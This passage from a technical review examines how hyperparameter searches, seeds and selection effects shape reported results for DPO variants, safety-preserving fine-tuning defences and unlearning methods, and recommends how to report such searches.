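Pan and colleagues searched in two stages to save compute. They fixed the learning rate at 0.0000006 and tried seven values of β, then tried four other learning rates with the two best values. This takes 15 trials instead of the 35 in a full grid, but can miss a β that works only at another learning rate. The best β was 0.005 for two models, 0.01 for a third and 0.05 for the fourth. They tried nothing below 0.005, so a lower value might have been better. The highest learning rate they tried, 0.000001, was the lowest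 that Chen and colleagues tried, although both teams used batches of 128 examples and one epoch. That rate was the best in 9 of the 16 final settings listed in *Pre-DPO*, which suggests that Pan and colleagues should have tried higher rates.

Both teams also tuned SimPO, a popular variant that its inventors presented as better than DPO. SimPO needs no starting model for comparison, uses the average log-probability per word and adds a target margin γ:

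L_SimPO = log(1 + e^(−(βd − γ))), where d = log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻|

Here |y| is the length of an answer. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in percent. The two teams used different judges, so scores are comparable only within a row:

| Source | Model | Preference data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Public collection | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Model's own answers, scored by a reward model | 36.3 | 33.8 |
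| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Public collection | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Own answers, scored by a reward model | 52.2 | 51.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own answers, scored by a reward model | 58.1 | 65.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own answers, compared by Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 66.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own answers, compared by Llama-3.1-70B | 73.1 | 85.3 |
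| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Own answers, compared by Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3 | 57.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Own answers, compared by Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8 | 61.1 |

SimPO outperforms DPO in four of the nine comparisons and does worse in the other five, even though it had more trials in both searches. Some of the differences are large, but which method does better changes with the preference data, even on a single model. SimPO therefore has no general advantage over a tuned DPO in these comparisons, though it may well be the better choice for a particular model and dataset.

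Pan and colleagues' own method uses a model already trained with DPO or SimPO as the π₀ for a new DPO run. It raised the length-corrected win rate by an average of 2.5 points over tuned baselines. Because it needs two training runs, they also compared it with DPO trained for two epochs. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two-epoch DPO scored 35.2% and the new method scored 39.3%. Extra training is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, though their list of best settings has no entry for the two-epoch runs.

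### Twenty variants at one setting

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 variants on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using five seeds for each. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant scored significantly higher than DPO on grade-school mathematics problems, not even the best, ORPO, which was 4.1 percentage points ahead. The experiment therefore couldn't reliably have detected the smaller gains that papers on new variants often report.

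All the methods used the same learning rate, so the result is good evidence that changing only the loss helps little at that rate. A variant might still do better at its own best settings.

SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li lists β = 0.1 and, for SimPO, γ = 0.5. If that β also applied to SimPO, the loss would reach its target margin only at d = 5, when the typical word of the preferred answer is about 150 times as probable as that of the rejected one. With the β of 2.5 and γ of 1.0 to 1.4 that Pan and colleagues selected, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1.8. Under Li's values, the loss would keep pushing the two answers' probabilities apart with almost the same force throughout training, which could damage the model much as an unbounded forget term does. *ξ-DPO* (2026) responds to the difficulty of setting SimPO's two coefficients by hand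 by replacing them with one computed from the data.

However, the settings weren't bad for every model. At seven billion parameters, SimPO came first at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size and rules out the switch to LoRA training as a likely cause. Another possible explanation is that the best settings change with model size, as Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO.

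None of these DPO studies measured how often a model answers harmful requests, so their relevance to safety is indirect. The next three studies measured this in models trained on harmless data.

### Gentler fine-tuning as a defence

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor training settings often cause this damage. They used settings from earlier work to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers. The model then failed to refuse 83 of 520 harmful requests (15.96%).

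They varied the following settings, and trained for more epochs where learning was slow:

- learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005
- batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256
- gradient accumulation over 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches, which means adding up the gradients of several batches before each step.

The learning rates tested on Llama-3.2-1B went as low as 2 × 10⁻⁸. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation generally made the model safer. Larger batches and more accumulation both reduce the number of steps. One epoch on Dolly takes about 900 steps with a batch size of 16 but 56 with a batch size of 256.

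The best combination, which they don't specify, cut the failure rate to 4.62%, or 24 requests. Their own method keeps a moving average of the parameters during training:

θ_average ← η · θ_average + (1 − η) · θ

The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat include a second collection of instructions, Alpaca:

| Data | Training | Conversation score (MT-Bench) | Harmful requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
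| Dolly | Earlier settings | 4.46 | 15.96 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.62 |
| Dolly | Moving average | 4.33 | 2.70 |
| Alpaca | Earlier settings | 4.98 | 18.46 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 4.67 | 8.08 |
| Alpaca | Moving average | 5.38 | 3.08 |

Replaying safety examples during training, one of the baselines that Kim and colleagues tested, gave a failure rate of 4.81% on Dolly. That looks impressive against the 16% from the earlier settings, but it is little or no improvement on the tuned ones.

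The moving average is harder to interpret. The experimental set-up gives η as 0.1, while the comparison of different values gives 0.25 for the same result. Under the printed formula with η = 0.25, the original parameters make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps. The averaged model would then be nearly identical to the latest one, so the averaging could not explain such a large gain in safety. A method that pulls the model back towards its original parameters at every step would fit the results better, but the formula doesn't do this. Anyone who wants to use the method should check the code first.

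### Whether the safer model has learned less

One objection is that gentle training keeps a model safe because it barely changes the model. At the lowest learning rate that Huang and colleagues tried, for instance, the undefended model was least harmful but had barely learned the task. Kim and colleagues' own results partly support the objection, since the model answered more harmful requests the further its parameters had moved from their original values.

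They reply with two experiments. When they trained for longer at a learning rate of 0.00002, the failure rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% while the conversation score held steady. They also added random noise to the original model's parameters and found that its refusals broke down at noise levels that left its conversation score mostly intact. This suggests that a model can learn something without changing enough to lose its safety.

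However, the conversation score doesn't measure whether the model learned Dolly, since a model that learned nothing would keep its original score. The tuned model also gave fewer acceptable answers to harmless prompts that resemble attacks, with its score falling from 80.5% to 74.8%. The scores for Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 fell too, by 8.6 and 5.2 points. Part of the safety gain may therefore be greater caution in general. The moving average avoided most of this drop on Llama and Qwen, but not on Phi.

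To settle the question, an experiment needs a task with checkable answers and a comparison at equal accuracy.

### Choosing settings by task accuracy

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) partly do this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models on tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they tried two sizes for LoRA's added parameters and two choices of layers, saved the model after each of five epochs, and kept the most accurate of the 20 versions. A developer who cares about the task would probably do the same.

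Chosen this way, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions did little harm to safety. The share of harmful answers never exceeded the original model's by more than two percentage points, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on mathematics. Safety usually got worse in the first epoch or two and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. A study that stopped after one epoch could therefore exaggerate both the damage and the need for a defence. These models also learned their tasks, which answers the objection to Kim and colleagues better than a conversation score can. But the learning rate stayed at 0.0002 throughout, so the study doesn't test whether a lower rate would help.

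Vishnubhotla and colleagues then compared LoRA with SafeLoRA, a defence that edits the finished update. In layers where the update differs too much from the alignment direction, which AsFT also uses, SafeLoRA keeps only the part along that direction. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers, both in percent, for the most accurate version of each method:

| Model | Mathematics, LoRA | Mathematics, SafeLoRA | Science, LoRA | Science, SafeLoRA |
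|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

On mathematics, SafeLoRA makes all four models less harmful than plain LoRA does, but the Llama models somewhat less accurate. On science, it leaves both of the larger models less accurate and more harmful than plain LoRA does. Across all four tasks, which also include multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, SafeLoRA is at least as good as plain LoRA on both measures in 5 of 16 cases, worse on both in 5, and safer but less accurate in 6.

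The multiple-choice results overstate SafeLoRA's safety advantage over plain LoRA. Qwen3-4B fine-tuned with plain LoRA had learned to answer with a single letter, and it often did so in reply to harmful requests too. The automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, and it rated 48.7% of the model's replies harmful, compared with 5.8% for SafeLoRA. Most of that gap probably comes from the judge's mistakes.

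Selecting the most accurate version of each method doesn't make their accuracies equal. On mathematics with Llama-3.2-1B, SafeLoRA is 4 points safer than LoRA but 3 points less accurate, and a LoRA model stopped at SafeLoRA's accuracy might have been safer or less safe than the LoRA model in the table. SafeLoRA may also be under-tuned here, because the researchers didn't vary the similarity threshold that determines which layers to edit.

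### The same recipe with another seed

Some differences between fine-tuned models come from chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run with five seeds and tested the models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of this difference comes from the randomness of the answers themselves, which the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Even repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model gave different scores at that setting.

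Kim and colleagues' improvement on Dolly was 11 points, only slightly more than this nine-point range, and they report one figure for each setting. The range comes from a different test and model, and chance variation may well be smaller when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues also found large improvements on three other models or datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But it could easily explain a difference of a few points between two defences.

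Fraser and colleagues also had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers with the same recipe. Kim and colleagues found almost no loss of safety with a third dataset, ORCA. After training on it, the model failed to refuse at most 0.19% of harmful requests. The choice of data can therefore matter as much as the training settings, and a defence tested only on Dolly and Alpaca faces unusually damaging data.

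The effect of longer training on safety remains uncertain. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose or stayed level over five epochs, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a team with three of the same members, mostly saw safety recover. The two studies used different learning rates, tasks and judges. Fraser and colleagues counted every answer that helped with the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a content filter flagged as harmful. When the later study applied both judges to Llama-3.2-1B, the model often became safer between the first and fifth epochs according to the content filter but less safe according to the compliance judge.

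## How much a reported best setting can overstate, and how to report the search

Yang and colleagues gave each unlearning method seven trials on TOFU, Dorna and colleagues gave most of theirs 27, and Yüce and colleagues gave each of theirs 50. A longer search raises the best score in two ways. The developer is more likely to find a setting that works, which is a real gain, and also more likely to get a high score by chance. Simple probability is enough to estimate both effects.

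### The chance of finding a working setting

Suppose a share p of the searched space lies in the working range. If a developer draws n settings at random, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share that works, p | Chance with 7 trials | Chance with 27 trials | Trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 94% | over 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 52% | 94% | 29 |
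| 5% | 30% | 75% | 59 |
| 1/27 | 23% | 64% | 80 |
| 1/81 | 8% | 28% | 242 |

The share 1/27 comes from the earlier example, in which three coefficients each work over a third of their range. Each additional coefficient of this kind roughly triples the number of trials needed.

The share p depends on the search's range and scale as well as on the method. In the invented example from the first section, λ worked from 0.3 to 1. A developer who draws λ between 0.1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale hits that range 17% of the time and needs 16 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Widening the search to 0.001 to 1,000 halves the share and raises the number of trials to 33. Drawing λ evenly between 0.1 and 100 on a linear scale would take more than 400 trials for the same chance, because nearly all the draws would be above 1.

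By the same formula, a short failed search proves little. If seven random trials all fail, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 35% of the space works. After 27 failures, that limit falls to about 10%. A baseline dismissed after seven failed trials may therefore still work over a fairly wide range of settings.

### What the best of several trials overstates

The expected maximum for n trials is the average best score a developer would get by repeating the whole search many times. If the scores of single trials follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected maximum exceeds the average trial by these amounts:

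| Trials | 1 | 3 | 7 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best trial (points) | 0 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.5 |

If a researcher gives their own method 27 trials and runs an equally good rival once, at its default setting, the researcher's method comes out 10 points ahead on average. The rival wins only one in 28 comparisons, because each of the 28 trials is equally likely to be the highest. Giving the rival seven trials cuts the expected gap to about 3 points.

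Part of the 10-point lead may be real. A trial's score is the quality of its setting plus luck, and the lead to expect in a repeat depends on how much each varies. If the quality of settings has a standard deviation of 4 points and luck has one of 3, the total standard deviation is still 5, because 4² + 3² = 5². The winning setting is then, on average, 6.4 points better than a typical one (16/25 of the lead), and the other 3.6 points are luck. With the two standard deviations swapped, only 3.6 points are real. A lower score when someone repeats the winning run is therefore normal and doesn't mean the original run contained an error.

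Luck affects both the training run and the evaluation. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes the luck of the original run, and testing on requests not used in the search removes the luck of the evaluation. A developer releasing one particular model can skip the new seeds, since a model that turned out well by chance is still good, but a researcher recommending the method needs them because other people will train with other seeds.

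Evaluation luck can be large even with hundreds of test requests. Suppose 27 models all answer 10% of harmful requests in the long run, and a developer tests each on 500. The measured rates would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the best model would appear to answer only about 7.4%. This assumes the models' errors are independent. In practice, similar models tend to fail on the same requests, which makes the effect smaller.

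A test set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance once someone has used it to choose that model. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who prefers a neural network to a simpler classifier because it did better on the test set. This choice biases the network's test score, just as tuning biases a model's validation score. The same bias arises when a team keeps revising a defence until it beats the baseline on the published test.

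*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that, for most problems of interest, the highest expected score among several options has no unbiased estimator. It recommends considering whether an estimate tends to be too high or too low. A claim of improvement is more convincing if the estimate tends to be too low and still beats the baseline. A held-out test tends to underestimate the highest expected score, because the chosen setting may be worse than the best one available.

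### Tuning curves

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score for every budget from one trial up to the number that the researchers ran. Plotted against the number of trials, these values form a tuning curve. It requires no extra training, because one random search supplies all the scores. If v₁ to v_B are the B scores sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate for a budget of n trials is

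sum over i of v_i · [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that v_i is the highest of n draws from the list, when the same trial can be drawn more than once. With scores of 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70, the estimate is 55 for one trial (the average) and 60.6 for two.

Which of two methods scores better can change as the search budget grows. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network on a task of rating film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the network had the higher one for larger budgets. In another test, which measured the budget in time, the best of three ways to represent words depended on whether the developer had two hours, a day or ten days. A table with one score per method would not show either result.

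Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much search lay behind published scores. In one case, the baselines seemed to have had too small a search budget. In another, matching the reported score would have taken about 18 days on one GPU, a requirement the paper hadn't mentioned. None of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference reported every detail that Dodge and colleagues recommend.

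Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial, unless all trials score the same. The bias arises because the same trial can be drawn more than once. Counting only sets of different trials removes it. In the example above, this raises the estimate from 60.6 to 62 for two trials, and from 66.3 to 70, the best score on the list, for five.

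The bias can make the worse of two models look better. In a simulation based on real document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the original estimate on average ranked a simple network above a better, more complex one at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. Tang and colleagues also tested 95% confidence intervals built by resampling the same trials. By a budget of 20 trials, these intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

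However, removing the bias doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, later compared three estimators by how often each led to choosing the worse model. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong choices, which suggests that a slightly biased estimate can be more useful if it varies less.

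*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that cover the whole tuning curve at once with the stated probability, whatever the distribution of the scores. It recommends plotting the median best score instead of the mean. For n trials, the median best score is the score that a single trial stays below with probability 0.5^(1/n). With 27 trials this probability is 97.5%, so only 2.5% of single trials exceed the median best score, and a search of 27 contains fewer than one such trial on average. The right-hand end of a tuning curve therefore depends on very few runs, and readers should give it little weight without a confidence band.

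A tuning curve shows one score, so a researcher who uses one for safety fine-tuning has to combine safety and usefulness, for example by plotting the best usefulness among trials that stay below a limit on harmful answers. The formulas for these curves also assume that settings are drawn independently at random, so they don't apply to Bayesian optimisation, where each trial depends on the earlier ones, or to a grid that the developer picked by hand.

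### What larger studies found about budgets

Two large studies measured the effect of the search budget directly. Neither tested safety methods, so their patterns are more useful here than their exact numbers.

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, compared variants of Adam and of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps in proportion to the gradient, on nine tasks. They argue that an optimiser's inventors should publish a probability distribution for each hyperparameter along with the update rule, because "a value close to 1" is too vague for an automatic search. When the search uses these distributions, a method that works well across a wide range of settings will do better at small search budgets than one with a slightly higher best result but a narrow range of good settings.

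Adam with only the learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget the researchers tried. On classification tasks, tuning more hyperparameters gave worse average results up to a budget of 16 trials and helped on some tasks after that. Across all tasks, the SGD variants were about 20% behind at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. Fully tuned Adam improved steadily but stayed 2% to 3% behind Adam with only the learning rate tuned. The researchers fitted the distributions on the benchmark that supplied most of their test tasks, so a search on a new task might go less well. Even so, for safety methods with several coefficients, fixing some of them at reasonable values may work better than tuning them all with 20 trials.

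In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded examples. They aimed for 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset and used nearly a million GPU-hours. Results varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations, or 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, results varied about as much across seeds as across settings.

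This explains why a developer needs both a search and repeated seeds. Early in a search, the developer learns more from trying new settings than from repeating old ones. Once the search has found settings that work well, the gap between the best trial and the tenth best may be mostly due to chance. The 92% figure may somewhat overstate the difference, because Omi and colleagues measured variation across seeds only at settings that scored near the top of each search, and poor settings may be less stable.

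Most of the improvement on control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 trials, which Omi and colleagues recommend as a practical compromise. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle than the scores, so a budget large enough to find a good model may be too small to show which method is better. On Atari games, however, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Yang and colleagues used seven trials on TOFU, fewer than either range.

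Omi and colleagues also looked for default settings that would spare later users the search. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of trials from other tasks and took the median of each hyperparameter. On a scale where 1 equals the performance in the recorded examples, these defaults scored 0.70 on new tasks, compared with 0.47 for a software library's defaults and 0.93 for full tuning. Similar defaults would be a sensible starting point for unlearning, but they wouldn't replace a search, because GradDiff's best λ changed with the size of the forget set.

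### Searches run by language models

A language model can now choose the trials in a hyperparameter search. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) built LLMTuna, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of each hyperparameter, a summary of the training code and the results of all earlier trials. The model then proposes the next setting. Each search stops after 30 trials, or sooner if five proposals in a row bring no meaningful improvement.

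In one comparison, LLMTuna reached an error of 0.9780 on its tenth trial. A standard automatic search reached 0.9808 on its 22nd trial and didn't improve in the remaining eight. The final errors differ by only 0.3%, and each search ran once, so the evidence that LLMTuna achieves a lower error is weak. The difference in the number of trials is more interesting, but it also needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

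Each training run takes as much compute as before, but a search needs fewer runs and less of a researcher's time, so it is easy to run many more searches. Selection effects then grow. In the normal-distribution example, the best of 1,000 trials beats the average by 16 points, compared with 10 for the best of 27. A search that quickly reaches the region of good settings also spends most of its trials there, and Omi and colleagues found that settings in that region matter no more than seeds. A growing share of each further improvement is therefore likely to be luck.

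Held-out tests prevent this from inflating the published result. Stern and colleagues tuned on one set of text, measured the final scores on another and averaged them over three seeds. Some of their searches also started from the best setting and full history of an earlier search, so "30 trials" undercounts the trials behind the result. A paper that uses such a tool should report the total number of trials across all linked searches and publish the prompts, the model version and the log of proposals. The model's training text may also include good settings for well-known baselines but none for a new method, which could bias a comparison even when every method gets the same number of trials.

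### What to report

Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, used a protocol that safety researchers could adapt. They compared seven optimisers on four tasks in training diffusion models, which produce text, molecules or images by removing noise step by step. They used the same search procedure for every optimiser, with 100 trials on two of the tasks and 50 on the other two. They then trained each winning setting three times at full length and reported the mean and spread of the final scores. They never reported the best score reached during a run, because choosing it would be another selection.

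An invented report for an unlearning method could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search space | λ from 0.1 to 100 and learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001, both drawn at random on a logarithmic scale; five epochs |
| Number of trials | 40, plus 6 pilot runs |
| Selection metric | Highest usefulness among trials with at most 10% harmful answers to 500 validation requests |
| Failed trials | 6 met both criteria, 31 missed at least one, 3 diverged; all scores released |
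| Final setting | Five new seeds, 500 unused test requests, every result listed |
| Nearby values | Half and double the chosen λ, two seeds each |
| Baselines | 40 trials each with the same metric, starting from the published settings |

A report should state the search space because the share p has no meaning without it. Readers also need it to check whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range, as it did in 12 of the 16 learning-rate searches by Chew and colleagues. When this happened, Bolatov and colleagues widened the range and searched again. They list the ten selected settings that still lie at an edge and warn that those optimisers may be better than their scores indicate.

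Readers can use the number of trials to estimate how much of a lead the search alone could have produced. Pilot runs count as trials because they shaped the search range. The length of each trial also matters. Bolatov and colleagues saved compute by running their trials for a fifth of the full training length. Shortened trials would be risky for GradDiff, because its best λ depends on the number of steps.

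Changing the selection metric can change how methods rank, as when GradDiff moved from last to first in *OpenUnlearning*. Bolatov and colleagues found a similar conflict between metrics on images of faces, where one optimiser ranked third on loss and last on image quality. Readers who know the selection metric can tell which other qualities the search could have made worse.

Failed trials are the only direct evidence of how hard a method is to tune. In the invented report, 6 of 40 trials worked, so p is about 15% and a new user would need about 19 trials for a 95% chance of success. With so few successes the estimate is rough, and the true number could be from about 9 to 50. If the report included only the best trial, readers couldn't make even this rough estimate. Releasing all the scores also lets other researchers draw the tuning curve or repeat the selection with a different metric.

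Researchers should rerun the final setting with new seeds and leave the run that won the search out of the average, because that run's luck helped to select the setting. With one of Bolatov and colleagues' winning settings, the Lion optimiser broke down in two of three repeats on a news-text task and recovered in the third. The number of seeds needed depends on the purpose. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one run in five, the formula for finding a working setting gives 14 seeds.

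Three seeds are also few for comparing methods. Bolatov and colleagues count a difference from the standard optimiser as resolved when it exceeds twice its standard error. With three seeds and normally distributed differences, chance alone would produce such a gap in about 18% of comparisons, or about one of the six on each task. They acknowledge making no correction for this. Their largest gaps, at 26 and 59 standard errors, are unlikely to be due to chance, but those just above two could be. Their charts also show validation scores, so a safety study that copies the protocol should add a separate test set.

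Scores near the chosen value show whether a slightly different setting would still work. They also help identify lucky results. A good result between two poor ones could reflect either a narrow working range or a lucky run, and repeating all three with new seeds would distinguish the two. This check takes only a few runs and is especially useful for a loss coefficient that later users will copy to another model.

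The baselines' tuning budgets matter as much as the new method's, because a paper usually claims a difference in performance between them. In Omi and colleagues' study, tuning reversed the ranking of two well-known algorithms across 49 datasets. Even with equal numbers of trials, a comparison can be unfair if the search leaves out a setting that matters to the baseline. Stern and colleagues reproduced a published method that trains a language model on artificial patterns before ordinary text, and it improved the model's predictions by 5.4%. They then changed the scale of the random initial values in part of the network, which earlier comparisons had held fixed. The baseline improved by 9.0%, and the method's advantage disappeared.
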